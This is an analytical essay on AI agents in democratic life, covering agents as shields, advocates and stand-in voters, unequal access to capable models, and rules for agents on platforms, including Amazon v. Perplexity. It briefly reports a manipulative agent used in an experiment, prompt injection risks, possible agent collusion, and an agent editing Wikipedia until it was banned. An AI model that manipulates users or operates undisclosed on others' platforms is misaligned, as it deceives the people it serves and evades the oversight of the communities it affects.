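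As a shield, an agent would protect its user from surveillance and manipulation, for example by hiding her digital traces or warning her when a companion starts to steer her. Researchers have begun to test simple versions of this. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), everyone in a randomised experiment talked to the same manipulative agent, but only some saw annotations that pointed out its tactics. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that even a general warning before the conversation helped. If a warning is enough, a shield may not need to be an agent. That would be an advantage, because an agent has to read someone's private conversations to guard them.

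An agent acting as an advocate would assert its user's rights, for example against someone who uses groundless lawsuits to silence critics. Organisations could also use agents to consult millions of members and build coalitions. Lazar and Cuéllar think this could make a large difference because collective action takes so much time. They admit that people who bring groundless lawsuits could use agents too.

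### Speaking and voting for an absent citizen

In all three roles, agents help people who still take part themselves, but Lazar and Cuéllar object to agents that replace them. They use the political theorist Mark Warren's list of what democratic institutions must do: include everyone who is entitled to take part, form a shared agenda and will, and make collective decisions. They think each of these functions loses value or legitimacy when people automate it.

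Suppose a town holds an evening meeting about closing a bus route. A nurse who depends on the bus works nights, so she sends an AI agent briefed on her views. It speaks and then votes on her behalf.

The case for allowing this is strong. Without the agent she has no voice, and the decision is left to people who have free evenings. She already delegates to councillors who have never met her, while the agent has information about which bus she takes and why she needs it. She can also instruct the agent and correct its mistakes. Lazar and Cuéllar's own account supports her, since they say people should have some choice between participating and delegating.

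They would answer that the agent gives the nurse only a substitute for inclusion. Some of her reasons for taking part require her to be there, and her neighbours don't include her by listening to her agent. They are right, but she would have missed the meeting anyway, so she loses nothing that night by sending the agent. The harm comes later, if the town decides it no longer needs to hold meetings at times when nurses can attend.

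Their point about forming a shared will is harder to answer. Discussion is valuable partly because it changes the people in it. The nurse might learn that closing the route would pay for a school bus, and come to see the decision differently. If her agent ignores that argument, it does little more than a letter from her would. If the agent changes its position in response, she may wake up to find that it has voted on her behalf to close her own bus route, even though she hasn't changed her mind.

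Lazar and Cuéllar argue that decision procedures must be simple and transparent, so that the losers can see how they lost and have reason to accept it. Neural networks are too complex for that, even when anyone can inspect their weights. This is a strong objection to a system that predicts what citizens want and computes the result. It is weaker against the nurse's agent, because people can still count the votes, and a human voter's reasoning is hidden too. But if half the town uses agents built on the same model, one change to that model could swing the vote, and the count wouldn't reveal it.

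The nurse could avoid most of these problems if the agent only delivered her message and reported what others said, and she cast the vote herself later. Lazar and Cuéllar would seem to allow this, because they welcome AI that helps citizens understand each other. According to the MINT Lab's summary of a 2026 article, Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali similarly argue that language models should strengthen the informal public sphere rather than automate formal decisions.

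### Who gets a capable agent?

This only helps citizens who can get a good agent, and Lazar and Cuéllar expect that most people will be able to. They contrast today's AI with the era of mainframe computers, when engineers vetted every program before running it. Many companies can now train leading models, prices are falling, and Lazar and Cuéllar think citizens don't need the best models.

Later evidence mostly supports them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that the price of the cheapest model at GPT-4's level fell about 60-fold in 45 months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight ones. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. The research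 group Epoch AI found that the lag on its own index had averaged four months since January. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Kimi costs half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5.

But few people could run such a model at home. According to Mozilla, the best model that runs on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below the leader on a widely used index, while one that runs on a whole server scores ten points below. Most people would therefore have to rent a strong open model from a company, which may run out of capacity. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers.

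Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that companies keep private or share with only a few others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, so that they could secure their software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

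How much these gaps matter depends on the task. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish between having an agent at all, having a good one, and having many. An adequate agent can fill in a benefits form but may lose a negotiation. Sharp and colleagues cite studies in which stronger agents consistently got better deals from weaker ones. The number of agents matters too, since a company could run ten thousand and flood a public consultation to which each resident sends one comment. Lazar and Cuéllar's claim that citizens don't need the best agents is therefore plausible for cognitive prosthetics, but doubtful for shields and advocates, which have opponents.

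### Public models and the centralisation dilemma

Unequal access is one argument for public funding. Lazar and Cuéllar say democracies could invest in advanced AI that supports democratic freedoms, and could reform the chip market to increase competition. As a small precedent, a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and, Mozilla reports, released its weights, data and training code. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", which would entitle every citizen to a minimum level of help from AI. A state could provide this by running an agent itself or by subsidising private ones, but they warn that backing a single provider could lock everyone into using it.

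Another problem with a state-run agent is that it would hold information about which citizens were planning a protest, and any future autocrat would inherit the agent. Publicly funded models that anyone can download are safer in this respect, because a new government can't recall the copies or read what people say to a model on their own machines. People without the hardware would still need someone independent to run the model for them, and keeping these models on par with those of the leading companies would be very expensive.

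Wide access also faces Lazar's dilemma that centralising control of dangerous AI could itself damage liberal democracy. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview is a small example. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold a tool that could help attackers, and the organisations it selected got time to repair their software, but a private company decided who would get protection first.

In his slides, Lazar asks how to advance safely without concentrating too much power, and suggests that models should advocate for their users' basic rights. That doesn't settle who should have a model that could help someone shut down a power grid. Safeguards like those on Fable 5 are a reasonable compromise for a model that its developer hosts, since they withhold dangerous help and leave the rest available. They are much less useful on downloaded models, because users can remove them.

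If open models keep trailing by only a few months, a company that restricts its model gains only a few months of safety. To make the restriction last, governments would have to stop others from releasing comparable open models. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. Such a ban might prevent some attacks, but it would take away the models that Lazar and Cuéllar hope will free citizens from relying on companies' goodwill.

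## Rules for agents acting on other people's platforms

An agent that runs on a downloaded model and answers only to its user is still of little use if the websites she needs block it. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), Pattison, Boulos, Kolt, Changbai Li, Tiziano Piccardi and Lazar argue that such blocking is now the main obstacle to agents that serve their users. They think models became capable enough in late 2025, so what an agent can do for someone now depends mostly on which sites let it in.

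Until about 2024, websites kept out unwanted programs by using a file called robots.txt, which asks automated visitors to avoid certain pages, and by watching for signs of automation, such as requests sent faster than a person could send them. Some early AI crawlers ignored the file and hid the signs. Today's agents can operate the user's own logged-in browser, which makes them hard to tell apart from the user. When sites put up stronger barriers, developers soon get around them.

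Many sites ban automated access in their terms of service, and an executive at X threatened to ban users who experimented with it. Some sites secretly block or slow agents, so the user sees only that her agent failed. Few of these measures distinguish an agent sent by a paying customer from a program that copies the whole site.

### Three principles

Pattison and colleagues propose three principles: delegation, transparency and proportional restriction. Under the delegation principle, anyone entitled to use a service may ordinarily use it through an agent. With this delegated access, the agent exercises its user's entitlement and needs none of its own. Pattison and colleagues compare it to medicine, where someone who makes decisions for an unconscious patient exercises the patient's authority, so blocking the decision-maker also blocks the patient.

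Pattison and colleagues argue that a service's reason for forbidding customers to lend their accounts to friends doesn't apply to agents, because a friend might otherwise have paid for the service, while an agent would never have been a separate customer.

Suppose a woman subscribes to a news site and sends an agent to read its coverage of a strike. She has paid, and the agent would never have bought its own subscription. But the publisher set the price for people who read a few articles a day, and an agent could read everything on the site. The publisher might say that it sold her only the right to read the site herself. The theory of delegation can't settle this, because it shows only that her agent may do what she is entitled to do, and the dispute is about what her subscription entitles her to do.

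The principle is really a proposal to limit the conditions that platforms may attach to access, and it has to be justified by the good that agents would do. Pattison and colleagues argue that agents could save people time, make it easier to leave a platform, and give ordinary users the kind of help rich people get from lawyers and brokers. They also accept that an agent must observe any limit that binds its user, so the site could cap the number of articles if the cap applied to all subscribers.

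The transparency principle applies to both the site and the agent. The site has to disclose which agents it admits, which it blocks, and why, so that the subscriber can tell whether she needs to switch agents or newspapers. Her agent has to identify itself and the person who authorised it, because the site otherwise can't tell it from a scraper using a stolen password.

Some readers are entitled to anonymity. Anyone can read a free page about addiction without giving a name, but a user would lose that anonymity if her agent named her. Pattison and colleagues suggest that her agent should instead declare that somebody has authorised it, without revealing who. This would protect her only if nobody could trace the declaration to her. If her agent showed the same number on every visit, sites could combine their records to build a profile of her, and whoever issued the number might know her name.

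Under the principle of proportional restriction, a platform may restrict agents only to address concrete risks, and each restriction must pass a three-part test from constitutional law. The restriction must be suited to its aim, it must be the mildest way to achieve that aim, and its drawbacks must not outweigh its benefits. Evidence of risk can come from past incidents or from safety tests that reveal a credible way for agents to cause harm. Acceptable grounds include server load, fraud, other people's privacy, and the protection of places meant for humans, such as support groups, but not keeping customers locked in.

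If the subscriber's agent requests hundreds of pages a minute, the news site could slow it down, but a ban would fail the test because slowing it down would be enough. The site could forbid the developer from keeping the articles as training data. Keeping them would also breach the delegation principle, since the subscriber sent the agent to read about a strike, not to collect text for the developer.

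Developers would therefore have to identify their agents and keep them within the authorised task, and platforms would have to publish their rules and justify each restriction. Neither side has much reason to comply first. An agent that identifies itself is easy to block, so honest developers lose out unless platforms are already required to give good reasons for blocking.

### Is an agent like a browser?

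Pattison and colleagues say that an agent is in effect the browser its user has chosen, and that her choice of browser shouldn't matter to a site. The comparison fits the subscriber well, because the same articles reach the same person through the same account. Screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, also change how a page reaches its reader, and the law has long protected them.

But a browser shows a page and waits for the user, while an agent decides what to open next and may buy the wrong thing or be manipulated by a prompt injection. Two of the paper's arguments are in tension here. It stresses that agents exercise judgment when arguing that the old rules for bots don't fit them, but treats them as instruments when arguing that platforms should admit them.

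Both claims can be true. The entitlement belongs to the same person when they use an agent, but the agent changes what can go wrong and therefore which restrictions are reasonable. So the analogy supports a presumption of access but not a right to the same treatment as a browser. The analogy is weakest when an agent posts or edits, because other people then have to deal with the results. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist, built on Claude, began editing Wikipedia and creating new pages. Volunteers noticed and banned it after it admitted to being an AI. Pattison and colleagues think the ban was compatible with their principles.

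### The platforms' case

Platforms say that agents are expensive to serve. Pattison and colleagues report that an agent answering a single query may produce 20 times as much traffic as a person would, but their only source for this figure is the platforms, which benefit from a high number. The figure is believable for a task like comparing fares on thirty dates.

Most of the documented overload comes from programs that collect training data, and the principles would not protect those programs. By one estimate, they produced up to 32 times as much traffic as agents acting for users did at their 2025 peak on websites that use the security company Cloudflare. Agents' share will grow if people adopt them, and platforms could then charge to cover the cost or limit each agent's speed.

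The threat to advertising is more serious. An agent may fetch a page's text without loading the advertisements, and even if it loads them, its user won't see them. Pattison and colleagues reply that the law already lets people use ad blockers, and that the complaint "rings rather hollow" from large platforms that have repackaged publishers' work. The point about large platforms doesn't apply to a local newspaper. The point about ad blockers is also limited, because a site that legally has to tolerate them can still refuse to show its articles to people who use them.

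The paper isn't clear about what the newspaper may do. It says that preserving a particular advertising model does not justify banning agents, but also that publishers may impose restrictions based on cost if their revenue collapses before a replacement arrives. Lost advertising revenue is a cost to the newspaper. The most natural reading is that the newspaper may charge agents but not exclude them, which would work only if there were a practical way to collect the money.

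Platforms also argue that they built their services and shouldn't have to help rivals. The US Supreme Court largely agreed in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), partly because companies may invest less if they have to share what they build. Pattison and colleagues accept that this precedent is against them and want legislators to change the law. They add that platforms present themselves as neutral marketplaces to avoid liability for their users' conduct, and should therefore give up some control over how people reach what they host. That argument is fair for Amazon or X, but it doesn't apply to a newspaper, which chooses and pays for what it publishes. If readers see only an agent's summary, often without a source, the newspaper has less reason to pay reporters. Pattison and colleagues call this problem serious, ask AI companies to keep showing sources, and leave the rest to further research.

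They concede that agents create more opportunities for fraud and prompt injection, and that many agents together might collude or set off cascading failures. They reply that they defend access only for agents with authenticated credentials, a limited task and a duty of loyalty to their users. Those conditions would help with a rogue agent, but much less with harms that arise when thousands of well-behaved agents interact, since no single agent would have broken a rule.

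The standard of evidence makes this harder, because Pattison and colleagues reject restrictions based on speculative "what if" scenarios, and nobody can show how a million agents will affect a site before they arrive. Testing before release shows only how an agent behaves alone or in small groups. A platform could reasonably admit agents gradually and monitor the effects. The three-part test seems to allow that, although the paper doesn't propose it.

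### Amazon v. Perplexity

Pattison and colleagues dated their revised paper 16 July 2026. Less than three weeks later, an appeals court changed part of the law the paper describes. The case concerned Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent. When the user asks the agent to find something on Amazon, it sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome. A signal that the agent was active would have let Amazon block it, but Comet did not send one.

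Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. An older case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), favoured Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in that case that a platform could revoke a third party's access even if users had willingly shared their passwords.

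In March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept Comet's agent off Amazon while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but not Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit paused the injunction before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). Pattison and colleagues took the injunction as a sign that courts were starting to require permission from both the user and the platform.

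On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote that it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers, using the agent as a tool. Perplexity's servers exchange information with the user's computer and never contact Amazon's computers directly. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and an agent is not a person. Smith added that Amazon's interpretation of the law could make its customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

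The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon warned that the agent might not pick the best price or delivery method, which Smith considered too abstract to justify an injunction. Its expert described several security risks, but none involved Amazon's website, and only one involved a shopping website at all. Under the three-part test, a ban would require better evidence than this.

The ruling makes the paper's account of hacking law out of date, but the court didn't need to decide whose permission counts, because it found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers at all. *Power Ventures* therefore still stands. An agent that runs in its developer's data centre and logs in to Amazon from there looks more like Power Ventures' service than like Comet. If courts treat the two differently, developers will have a legal reason to run agents on users' own machines,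 which Kapoor and colleagues already want for privacy reasons.

The reasoning resembles the delegation principle but gives users much less, because it protects Perplexity from one kind of claim without requiring Amazon to admit anyone. Smith noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. He left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other areas of law, and whether a developer with more control over its agent would count as entering the site itself.

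Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contracts and technical blocking. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, from 20 September, people who sent Meta's new assistant Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice telling them that unauthorised agents violated the conditions they had agreed to. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The accusation could matter because Smith limited his decision to the facts before him. Amazon also plans to block Google's and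 OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

Relying on contracts shifts the pressure from developers to users. If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, she breaks its conditions when she sends an agent. The threat of losing her account may deter her more than a lawsuit deters Perplexity.

The three principles would support some of Amazon's complaints about Muse. According to Constantin, Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and shows people products without considering their shopping history. The transparency principle supports the first complaint. The second would justify a restriction if Amazon had evidence, but Meta says that Muse can't see passwords. The third is no reason to block an agent, since a customer may want suggestions that Amazon's software didn't choose.

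Muse also exposes a weakness in the principles. Meta is itself a platform company, and its agent may serve Meta's interests. Pattison and colleagues want agents to have a duty of loyalty to their users, but a shop can check who sent an agent much more easily than whose interests it serves. A right of access that didn't require loyalty would help the largest companies' agents enter each other's sites.

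### Credentials and payment

Much of the technology for identifying agents already exists. The OAuth 2.0 standard lets people give an app access to, for example, their calendar without sharing a password, and withdraw that access later. A related standard, OpenID Connect, lets one service confirm a person's identity to another. Pattison and colleagues cite proposals to extend both, so that an agent would carry a verifiable record of who authorised it and what it may do. The news site could check the record, let the agent read articles, and stop it from cancelling the subscription. Other credentials could prove that the agent's user is a subscriber without revealing her name.

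These credentials can't show what a developer does with an article afterwards, so enforcing rules against reuse would still require audits or lawsuits. They also give power to whoever decides which ones to accept. Cloudflare screens traffic for many websites and has proposed its own way to recognise well-behaved agents. If most sites adopted it, Cloudflare would hold governing power over agents everywhere. Open standards reduce this danger only if sites accept credentials from several issuers, including ones that serve people who run their own agents.

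Payment needs shared systems too. In *Amazon's fight with Meta*, Bishop (2026) lists payment among the unresolved questions about shopping agents. For publishers, Pattison and colleagues point to schemes that charge for each automated visit and marketplaces such as TollBit that could license content from many publishers at once. Such a marketplace can act as a clearinghouse, collecting payments from agents and dividing the money among publishers. Agents that judge whether an article is worth its price would make small payments less of a nuisance for readers, though Pattison and colleagues don't estimate whether these payments would replace the lost advertising revenue. Most of the existing deals they cite are between AI companies and large publishers.

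### The FTC and Congress

Pattison and colleagues think the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, could take some action under existing law. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices, which might cover a site that advertises full access while secretly blocking customers' agents. It also prohibits practices that cause substantial harm consumers can't reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the harm. The FTC probably couldn't create a general right of access, because appeals courts have recently struck down several of its major rules.

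This approach is much better suited to secret blocking than to what Amazon did to Muse. Amazon told customers it was blocking the agent, so they were not deceived, and they can avoid the harm by doing their own shopping. The FTC might make other platforms more honest about blocking without making them block less.

Competition law offers a narrower argument for allowing outside agents. Courts have sometimes punished companies for redesigning a product only to shut out rivals, as when a maker of biopsy guns changed its gun so that other companies' needles no longer fitted. A platform might lose on the same grounds if it altered its pages to block outside agents, with no benefit to users. Amazon has had its own agents since 2025, which gives it a motive to exclude others, but it would say that it was protecting customers' accounts.

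Change on the scale that Pattison and colleagues want therefore needs legislation. They think transparency, including common credentials for agents and public rules on blocking, is the most achievable part. They hope for support from both parties, since the left distrusts platforms' economic power and the right distrusts their influence over opinion.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would go further. Warner released it on 29 June 2026 as a discussion draft, to collect comments before introducing it in the Senate, so it has no legal force. His wider package of AI bills followed in July, and PYMNTS's *Top Democrat Unveils Broad AI Agenda With Focus on Financial Risk* (2026) describes it as expanding federal oversight of AI in markets, banking and national security.

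CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) reports that the draft would create a federal registry of trusted agents and make them act like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first. A Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *美國參議員推AI代理人法案 促建立聯邦審核信任名單* (2026), adds that the FTC would set security and identity standards and certify independent bodies to vet the companies that provide agents. Platforms with more than 50 million monthly customers or subscribers would have to let their users choose at least one approved provider. Users could grant and withdraw an agent's permission to act for them.

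The draft ties access to loyalty, which deals with the problem that Muse raises. It also exempts small publishers from the access requirement, which is sensible because losses would hurt them more. But "at least one" is a low minimum if a platform can admit a single large provider and refuse the rest. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home may have no provider for the FTC's inspectors to approve. The draft would also link every agent to its human operator's identity. The woman reading about addiction would then have to give up her anonymity to use an agent, unless sites see only that an approved body has checked her identity.
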